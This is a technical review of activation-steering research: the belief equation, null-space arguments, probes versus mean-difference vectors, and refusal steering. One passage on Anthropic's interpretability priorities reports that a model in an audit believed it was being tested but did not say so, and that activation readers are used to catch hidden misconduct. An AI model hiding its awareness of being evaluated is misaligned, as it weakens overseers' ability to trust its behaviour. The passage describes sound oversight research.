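The vector always adds 2 to the log odds, but this changes the probability by 38 percentage points near a tipping point and by less than two points when the model is already almost certain. A vector that seems to have no effect may therefore have a visible one once the prompt is slightly longer. The vector also replaces more examples when the prompt already contains more of them, because later examples add less evidence. It replaces 48 examples when the prompt contains 16 and 80 when the prompt contains 64.

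Calling the shift a change in the prior is partly an interpretation, because a constant in a sum could equally represent extra evidence that the model received before the prompt. To distinguish a prior from another kind of bias, one has to look at how the model responds to new evidence.

### The persona questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on persona questionnaires. Each question quotes a statement and asks "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer is yes for half the statements and no for the other half. The prompt contained 0 to 128 answered questions, followed by a new one. The researchers built a mean-difference vector for each of five personas and added it at one middle layer, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B.

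They combined 25 prompt lengths with 29 steering strengths and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts for each combination. Four fitted numbers (a, b, γ and α) then had to account for 725 averages per persona. To test the fit, they held out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results from the rest. The correlations between predicted and actual values were high in all three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters:

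| Model | Probabilities | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98, although the model needed fewer examples to adopt a persona. For personas that Llama 3.1 8B tended to match without examples, the correlation fell to 0.87. In a different task, the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the correlation was 0.96.

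The correlations for probabilities are less impressive than they look. Many of the averages lie close to 1, and most held-out strengths fall between strengths used in the fit, so other smooth S-shaped curves would probably do well too. The tipping points are a harder test, and they support the equation's main claim that examples and steering add up in log odds.

The layout of the questionnaire also rules out the simpler explanation that steering shifts every answer towards "yes" by the same amount, as adding a vector after the last layer would. Such a shift would have helped on half the questions and hurt on the other half. The layers above the steering vector must have turned it into "yes" for some statements and "no" for others, as we would expect if it changed a belief about the speaker. But a persona direction that the later layers combine with the statement would have the same effect,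 so the result does not favour beliefs over directions.

### Where the equation breaks down

The equation holds only for moderate steering strengths. The S-shaped response it predicts appeared between −3 and 3 for some personas and only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. At very large m, the probability of the persona's answer fell back to 0.5, the level of guessing, even after a long prompt, whereas the equation predicts a probability near 1. Steering also had no clear effect on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. That model may not represent beliefs linearly, or the mean difference may have been a poor steering vector for it.

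Another result fits the theory badly. Bigelow and colleagues computed their usual vectors from single questions, but they also computed some from prompts with several examples. Adding even one example noticeably changed the vector's direction, and when rescaled to equal length, the vectors from prompts with examples had weaker effects than the usual ones. If examples and steering change the same belief, these vectors should work at least as well. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this.

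The fit also describes averages over many prompts. Steering results vary from input to input, so the fit gives little information about any single prompt. The equation covers only a choice between a concept and its absence, and beliefs about quantities may not simply add together. In the experiments with lists of random numbers, Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the surface of hidden states for all averages and spreads by adding a curve for the average to a curve for the spread.

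Because the derivation assumes that beliefs are linear, it and the view that attributes are directions can both be true. The direction would describe how the network stores the belief, and the equation would describe how the belief affects the answer.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the belief account to free text, although they tested how a model interprets stories, not how it writes them. After each sentence of a story, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or angry the story was. Probes on hidden states from the story alone predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Such side effects were generally larger between emotions with similar patterns of ratings. The Bayesian view treats them as sensible inferences, since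 a sad story is more likely to contain anger than joy, but overlapping directions would explain them equally well.

### Tests by other groups

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in a setting where researchers can calculate the correct one, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each unseen state. At the best layer, linear probes recovered these probabilities with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For two of the four families of processes, the models' hidden states contained more information about the beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could supply, so the models were not just storing their next predictions.

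Balcells and colleagues then shifted the hidden states of the last ten letters from the current belief to another one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the predictions changed to those implied by the new belief, often with about the accuracy of the unsteered model. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is good evidence that beliefs affect predictions, though the part of the belief that determines the next-letter probabilities may account for the whole effect. The method also differs from ordinary steering because it computes a new vector for every position. In addition, the probes recovered probabilities, whereas in the belief equation a fixed step must change log odds.

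In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the equation to a task in which Llama 3.1 8B read random walks over 16 words, arranged in either a grid or a ring, and had to name a neighbour of the current word. The model could infer the layout, or it could copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the word and repeating whatever came next. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for the ring, which takes 64. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simple structures, but they compared only two graphs, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

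Their steering experiment is more informative. Adding the mean difference between grid and ring hidden states to the hidden states from ring walks moved the predictions about 45% of the way to those for grid walks. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The effect of steering was much weaker for connections absent from the prompt, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate in parallel.

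Adding evidence after steering tests more directly whether steering changes a prior. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An observer with no initial preference should expect heads half the time after seeing one head in two tosses or 20 in 40, but the next few tosses should shift that expectation much more after two tosses than after 40. They built a mean-difference vector from records with 75% and 25% heads, added it once at the last tokens of a record, and then appended 16 new tosses.

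At first, the vector changed predictions as much as a real difference between records did. After the new tosses, at most 12% of its effect remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place, so the new evidence removed it, not the extra text. Li and colleagues suggest that these models store no count of past evidence and instead attend to the tosses in the prompt each time, where nothing supports the added vector. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of one such vector lasted at least as well as that of a real record, with 40% remaining compared with 29%. This may be because most of that model's layers carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier tokens, although the model is also larger and newer.

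Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering vector active while the model read the examples. Li and colleagues describe the effect of such steering as a constant shift in log odds that evidence does not remove. This agrees with the equation, but a prior about a coin should matter less as tosses accumulate. On this task, constant steering therefore looks more like a lasting bias than a prior.

In the two smaller models, the vector also changed the probability of heads as the next token but hardly changed the stated estimate of how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, though both supposedly express the same belief. Even without steering, the nine open models that Li and colleagues tested were not consistent Bayesians. They treated 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 when the prompt listed each toss, and as if they were 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Three models that wrote out the counts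 before answering came much closer to 64, at 58 to 67 in either format. "Belief" may therefore be a good summary of a model's answers in one format without being a single quantity inside the network.

If steering reproduced the effect of examples inside the network, inserting the hidden state that good examples produce should also work. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and on changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. In prompts whose examples had wrong answers, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the state from a correct prompt. Doing this at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of doing it at that layer and all later ones.

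A steering vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads achieved 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. But the vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect examples, and at natural size they had little effect. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical. The belief equation could still predict the answers of a model steered this way, since it does not specify how the network produces them. However, these vectors did not recreate the state that examples produce at that layer.

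## The view that successful steering shows little about representation

Sceptics question an assumption shared by all the views described so far, that successful steering is evidence of how a model represents an attribute. If a vector makes text more formal, the later layers must respond to it, but they might respond in the same way to vectors that have little to do with how the model encodes formality. The translation vector that Shih and colleagues studied fits this suspicion, because it worked only when it was 26 times as long as the natural difference between hidden states.

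### Components that the later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the objection a mathematical form. For a small enough push, steering changes the logits by approximately

change in logits ≈ α · J · v

Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes when one entry of the hidden state rises slightly. Its null space is the set of vectors that J maps to zero. Adding one of these vectors to v does not change the logits.

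If the later layers respond only to the first entry of the formality vector (3, −1) from the earlier example, and add that entry to the log odds of "therefore" against "so", then steering with the vector raises the log odds by 3. Steering with (3, 4) or (3, 29) has the same effect, because the extra (0, 5) or (0, 30) lies in the null space. Yet the cosine similarity between (3, −1) and (3, 4) is only 0.32, and between (3, −1) and (3, 29) it is −0.22. Nobody could tell from the text which vector the program had added. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call steering vectors non-identifiable, meaning that infinitely many of them fit the same behaviour.

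The algebra is correct, but the word overstates what it proves. All three vectors contain (3, 0), which produces the entire effect, and anyone with access to the weights can compute J and find that component. So a steering vector may include components that have no effect, but it doesn't follow that unrelated directions can produce the same effect.

The proof is also local, and J changes from one prompt to the next. Suppose that on another prompt the later layers also add half of the second entry. Then (3, −1) raises the log odds by 2.5 and (3, 4) raises them by 5. An extra component must lie in the null space for every prompt to have no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts share a null space because the weights are fixed, but they do not measure J. Even a single prompt may not have an exact null space, since a few thousand entries feed into tens of thousands of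 logits and every direction could affect some token. A component that doesn't affect the next token can also affect later ones through the keys and values.

### How long were the random additions?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean difference, v, from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with v alone or with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and used existing classifiers to score the texts generated from 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over ten random additions per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible.

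These values are about as low as they could be, because two identical vectors would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance if the texts were independent samples. With 50 random additions per trait, the means varied more. Three of the ten exceeded 0.2, and the highest was 0.29, for sentiment in Qwen.

However, the random vectors added to v had a length of one, while v was a mean difference that had not been rescaled, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report its length. If v had a length of 10, each addition turned it by less than six degrees, and it is no surprise that the text hardly changed.

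Even if the added vector is long, an unchanged formality classifier score would not necessarily count against the view that attributes are directions. On that view, adding a vector at right angles to the formality direction should not change formality. The null-space argument involves a stronger claim, that the addition leaves the whole output unchanged.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing that claim. There the random additions are as long as v, and the measure is how far all the next-token logits move. These are the further shifts that the additions caused, as a share of the shift from v itself:

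| Trait | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 54% | 94% |
| Sentiment | 71% | 93% |
| Truthfulness | 59% | 105% |
| Politeness | 84% | 100% |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 85% |

If the later layers were insensitive to the additions, every figure would be close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a different conclusion because they compare the additions with a third condition, in which a random vector of the same length replaces v. The additions moved the logits 27 to 53% less than the replacements did. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, and when the two are at right angles, this changes the hidden state √2 times as much as an addition does. If the later layers were equally sensitive to every direction, the additions would therefore have 0.71 times the effect of the replacements. Qwen's ratios are 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v moved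 Llama's logits further than random vectors of the same length did. If anything, this suggests that v is a special direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's fallback argument is that random additions disturb the logits incoherently, without pushing any trait in one direction. That may well be true, but the argument no longer relies on the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate the size of the null space. Across 200 prompts, the hidden states varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048, and the paper treats the rest as having no effect on the later layers. But 200 states can vary in at most 199 directions, so the method would have found more than 90% of either space empty in any model. It also measures the directions in which hidden states vary, which may not be the directions to which the later layers are sensitive. Venkatesh and Kurapath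 concede that they haven't shown the two are the same, and the table suggests that they aren't. If only 57 of Llama's dimensions mattered, a random vector would have about an eighth of its length in them.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states for the same prompts vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across traits and models, yet the texts they produced never differed by more than about 0.25 in Cohen's d. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, but the texts differed by only 0.19.

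Two vectors that have no effect on sentiment would also give this result. The paper plots trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 and states that the vectors reliably steer, but it doesn't report an effect size for either vector relative to no steering. The logit measurements show that the mean difference changed the model's predictions, but not that it changed the trait.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the same data define it equally well with every entry negated. In the linear approximation, negating a vector reverses its effect. If the component made Llama's texts as positive as the mean difference did, negating it should therefore make them more negative. If negating it left their sentiment unchanged, neither version was steering sentiment.

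One result is hard to reconcile with equivalence. In a further comparison of v with and without a random addition, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise in the scores raises the standard deviation, which would normally make d smaller.

### Looking for the matching feature

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tests whether steering vectors encode their target concepts by writing each vector as a sum of features, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. If a vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should rank high in the sum. The experiment covered 950 concepts from two benchmarks, AxBench and the security-themed CryptoBench, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of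 concepts.

None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did better than chance after a correction for running 20 tests. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, for example, guessing would put the right one in the top 20 for about one concept in 950. Vectors computed directly from hidden states did resemble some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The best support for the sceptics here is that vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

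It is less clear that the autoencoder's features are the right standard, since different teams obtain different features and the labels can mislead. A label based on the texts in which a feature is most active may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", in the words of the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). For example, a feature that is active in recipes might make the model produce numbered lists when a program increases its activation. There would then be no reason to expect that feature in a vector that made the model write about cooking.

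A mean difference may also be too mixed to match any one feature. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each hidden state from texts that had an attribute with the most similar state from texts that lacked it, then trained a small autoencoder on the differences. Their vector for unsafe replies contained components for refusing requests, presumably because dangerous requests often lead to refusals. Removing these components changed the model's behaviour as intended. The researchers do not claim that this decomposition is the only possible one, and they used language models as judges to help select the components. Still, the result shows how a vector can steer behaviour without resembling the feature it is named after.

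A standard autoencoder also can't give features negative strengths, which makes sense for hidden states but not for differences between them. If formal texts differ from informal ones mainly in having less slang, the formality vector is mostly a negative amount of the slang feature, which such an autoencoder can't express. Shukla's result would therefore be most convincing if the same procedure reliably found the right feature in vectors known to contain it.

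### Evidence that would tie a direction to an attribute

Successful steering shows that a direction has an effect. To show what the direction represents, researchers have to rule out other attributes that would produce the same results. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for correctness in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. Models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a vector from wrong to correct answers might represent correctness or merely which answer the model already gives more probability. Questions where the model gives a wrong answer more probability can distinguish these two possibilities.

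They built the vector by averaging the differences between Gemma-3-4B's activations for correct and wrong answers, then added it while the model answered questions about social bias and safety. The steering favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. Probes gave a similar result. On a school science test, probes trained only to pick the more probable of two wrong answers chose the correct answer for 70 to 83% of new questions, compared with 50 to 65% for choosing the answer with the highest average log probability per token.

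So the "correctness" vector seems to amplify whatever preference the model already has. A defender could answer that a model has no access to correctness beyond its own judgments, so a vector for what the model treats as true should behave this way when the model is mistaken. That reply seems fair, but accepting it means dropping the label "correctness". The experiment also concerns choices between fixed answers, and it is not obvious what the corresponding rival explanation would be for formality or sadness.

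Another check is whether the same direction appears in different formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task it would otherwise learn from examples. For the same concept, vectors taken from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those taken from multiple-choice questions, although both made the model perform the task. Other attention heads represented the concept more consistently across formats. Some vectors described earlier do better on this check. Those of Beaglehole and colleagues carried over from English to other languages, and Anthropic's emotion vectors carried over from stories to multiple-choice questions.

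Finding a steering direction among those that the model's own neurons write into the residual stream would also help show that the model uses it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that these neurons' vectors steer about as well as vectors from trained methods. The model already uses such a vector in the relevant contexts, so its link to the model's computation is less speculative than that of a vector found only by its effects.

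Steering results need controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For steering, the obvious controls are no vector, the negated vector and random vectors of the same length.

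### A change of aim at Anthropic

Some of the researchers who did most to popularise directions and features have changed their goals. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

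Part of Anthropic's reason is urgency. According to Lindsey, newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so inspecting hidden states becomes more important for catching misconduct. To make hidden states readable, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The sceptics' question applies here too, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards faithful descriptions, if at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

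The change of aim is only weak evidence about steering vectors. A team can stop seeking a complete account of a model because the work is slow and other problems are urgent, even if many attributes do have directions. Some researchers are also less pessimistic. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata as saying that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the outlook for understanding the models' mechanisms may be far better than he had feared.

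## Whether the direction that detects an attribute also changes it

A linear probe and a steering vector both have one number for each entry of the hidden state, so researchers can train a probe and add its weights to the hidden state as a steering vector. The results are often disappointing. Fan and colleagues needed very large strengths to steer with probe weights, which suggests that these weights steer poorly. Part of the reason is statistical and would apply even if each attribute were represented perfectly along its own direction.

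### Why the best probe leans on quiet entries

Suppose formal texts average one unit higher than informal ones in each of two entries, so the mean difference is (1, 1). Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 4, perhaps because it also varies with topic, and the second has a variance of 0.25. The one-unit gap is then half a standard deviation in the first entry and two standard deviations in the second, so a good probe should rely mostly on the second.

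The Fisher discriminant, a standard linear probe, does this by dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance within the groups:

w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

Its cosine similarity with (1, 1) is 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. If both groups follow bell curves, w scores a random formal text higher than a random informal one 93% of the time. The mean difference, used as a probe, does so 75% of the time. This share is called the AUROC, and chance would give 50%.

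In real hidden states the entries also vary together, and the formula becomes

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within the groups. The probe can then use an entry that carries no information about the attribute. Suppose the first entry tracks formality plus sentence length, the second tracks sentence length alone, and both groups have the same average length. The mean difference is (1, 0), but the best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the length from the first. Adding (1, −1) to a hidden state would make the text more formal and also shorten its sentences, although formal texts in this example are no shorter than informal ones.

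Braun notes that the two directions coincide if the covariances are equal and spherical, meaning that both groups vary by the same amount in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that they coincide exactly when the mean difference is an eigenvector of Σ. The same proof shows that the cosine between the two directions is at least the smallest variance divided by the largest. This lower bound is only 1/16 in the first example, so it guarantees little when variances differ a lot.

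None of this proves that the mean difference is the better vector to add. Suppose a probe predicts a quantity f that the model itself computes from the hidden state h, such as the log odds of its next word. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a classical identity that holds when h follows a bell curve:

Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, f(h)) = average of ∇f(h)

The left side is the best linear predictor of f, including the correction for covariance. The right side is the average gradient, the direction in which a small change raises f most on average. Because the two are equal, the corrected direction is the right one to add here. So it matters whether the labels describe a text the model has read or something the model is about to do. The identity is only approximate for real hidden states, and Yan and colleagues found larger errors in the early layers of Qwen3-8B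 than in the late ones.

### From the probe to the mean difference

Earlier comparisons usually tested one probe against one mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between them:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. The researchers measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry. In the two-entry example, the angle to the mean difference shrinks from 41 degrees at λ = 0 to 24 degrees at λ = τ and 5 degrees at λ = 10τ. In practice, λ must be greater than zero because the researchers had fewer texts than a hidden state has entries, so Σ has no inverse.

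They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the probes separated true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, the probes separated positive from negative Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

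A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They set it to the value produced by a push along the mean difference with a tenth of the hidden state's length (a hundredth in Gemma). The pushes were gentle, with divergences below 0.003.

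Probing worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe and the mean difference steered about equally well, and directions between them did 27 to 56% better.

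The sentiment result turned out to depend on the texts. The probes had read up to 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the unfinished sentence. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matching texts. In these results, an effect of 1 equals that of the mean difference, and the last column is for the λ that steered best on a separate set of texts:

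| Attribute and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ–3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 32τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 3τ | 10τ or more | 0.54 | 0.99 |

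In every row, steering worked best at a larger λ than probing did. The mean difference itself did not always steer well, and in Gemma it steered truthfulness so weakly that even the direction at τ did better.

The researchers repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model. Steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, although in four of those the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference did not affect truthfulness at all. Neighbouring layers of one model are hardly independent, so these results are strong evidence about the three models and two attributes tested, but much weaker evidence about attributes in general.

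Assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour predicts most of the pattern. A direction's effect should then be proportional to its cosine with the mean difference times the maximum push strength within the side-effect limit. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the maximum strength was only 1.3 to 1.5 times that for the mean difference, too little to make up for the low cosine. Across the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or more in all six cases.

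Probes may also steer weakly because the later layers respond less to their directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how much small pushes along a direction change the predicted probabilities, for 50 concepts in four models. Mean differences had 26% more influence than trained probes of the same length. Restricting the probes to the 128 directions with the most influence raised the median steering score by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Qwen and Mistral in between, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so the restriction mainly fixed a problem that affects mean differences less.

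Adding a probe's weights to a hidden state always raises that probe's own score, so the only fair test of whether the direction changes the attribute is the steered model's output. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control of probe scores with this method but warns that such control does not guarantee good text.

### JSON and the capital of Norlandia

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes one behaviour where the direction that detects it also controls it, and one where it doesn't. Gemma 2 2B normally wraps JSON in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output vector of the code-block marker from that of the opening brace. The resulting vector separated hidden states that led to clean JSON from those that led to a code block. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply, and the JSON stayed valid. None of 100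 random vectors did this.

The other behaviour was declining to answer questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Probes separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, yet the model invented an answer about 70% of the time. Galeone and colleagues built a detection vector from the output vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", minus those of confident ones such as "Paris". They built a second vector for declining from words such as "No" and "cannot", minus words such as "Yes". The detection vector also separated the two sets of questions almost perfectly, but its cosine with the declining vector was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

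Galeone and colleagues warn that this angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar angle, yet it declined every question about invented things. Many directions can also detect the same attribute. The mean difference between the two sets of questions was also a near-perfect detector, though it was almost at right angles to the detection vector built from words. Even for JSON, the mean difference was nearly at right angles to the vector that worked. The researchers conclude that it is more useful to ask whether the vector that steers can also detect. The JSON vector could, but the vector for declining had an AUROC of only about 0.7.

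The hand-picked words are another reason to distrust the angle. Both vectors add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the output vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The agreement between models may therefore come more from the word lists than from anything the models have in common.

Adding the detection vector cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, so "failed control" is also too strong a description. In a small comparison with 20 invented things, it produced refusals 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the part of the declining vector perpendicular to it. A mixture of the two, turned 15 degrees from the detection vector, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. But in those tests the researchers compared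 the mixture only with no steering, so they haven't shown that the turn itself helped. All the models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and most tests used 20 to 55 questions per condition.

The mean difference did worst, since adding it made the model invent more answers. The groups differed from those in Sadeghi and Becker, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Questions about Norlandia and Norway differ in whether the place exists, but the model may answer both or decline both.

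### Steering towards "unknown"

In their second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker grouped questions by the model's own answers. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed it to answer "I don't know", and collected its most probable answer and five random samples for each question. The "unknown" vector was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The model had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions in the group with no correct answers, so the vector mostly contrasts declining with answering correctly.

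They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two of the samples repeated the wrong answer, and confident if at least four did. Steering towards "unknown" raised the share of questions that the models declined by these percentage points:

| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | 7 | 9 | 1 |
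| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The probe direction now steered almost as well as the mean difference, with gains of 32, 28 and 18 points on uncertain errors. This is expected from the identity for a model's own outputs, although some of the chosen probes were already fairly close to the mean difference.

The probe was also useful for deciding when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker applied the vector only to questions that the probe flagged, and compared this with steering all questions more weakly, at a strength that lost as many correct answers. Selective steering raised refusals on uncertain errors more in all three models, by 25 points against 12 in Qwen but only 17 against 15 in Gemma.

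Steering rarely supplied a correct answer. When the model's main answer was wrong but one of its samples was right, steering corrected 3 to 11% of the answers, about as many as a random vector did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar result for a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored a correct attempt at a logic question higher than an incorrect attempt at the same question 74% of the time. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and the mean difference, but none consistently made the model more successful. The tests were small, but a hidden state may show that an argument is going wrong without containing a better one, in which case no probe direction could supply the better argument.

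### Moving directions between models

Models have hidden states of different sizes, so a vector from one can't be used directly in another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between each pair of their models. The map from model A to model B converts a steering vector from A for use in B, but converting a probe requires the transpose of the map from B to A. For example, if every hidden-state entry in B is twice the matching entry in A, a push of 1 in A becomes a push of 2 in B, but a probe weight of 1 must become 0.5 to give the same score.

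Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons (six ordered pairs of models and two attributes). AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes a slightly worse probe look better than it is. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79%, the larger share in nine of the 12 comparisons. By the criteria the researchers set in advance, nine of the comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the test texts much less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

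Other results on transfer are mixed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving steering vectors for a reply's language between two sizes of Gemma 2. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, had more success with vectors defined by their effects. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. This figure compares the rotation with another map, not with the target model's own vectors, and producing a particular word is a narrower goal than being truthful. Still, the result suggests that steering directions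 can transfer well if researchers choose them by what they change.

### What the four views predict

The simplest version of the view that attributes are directions predicts that the direction that detects an attribute also changes it. This holds for JSON formatting and for the choice of language in two small models, where *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that directions found in the hidden states also control the output. It does not hold for truthfulness or sentiment. A more careful version, which treats a hidden state as a sum of concept vectors, fits the evidence better. In that version, the mean difference estimates the vector for one concept, while the best probe must also correct for all the others, so the two should differ in roughly the way Sadeghi and Becker measured.

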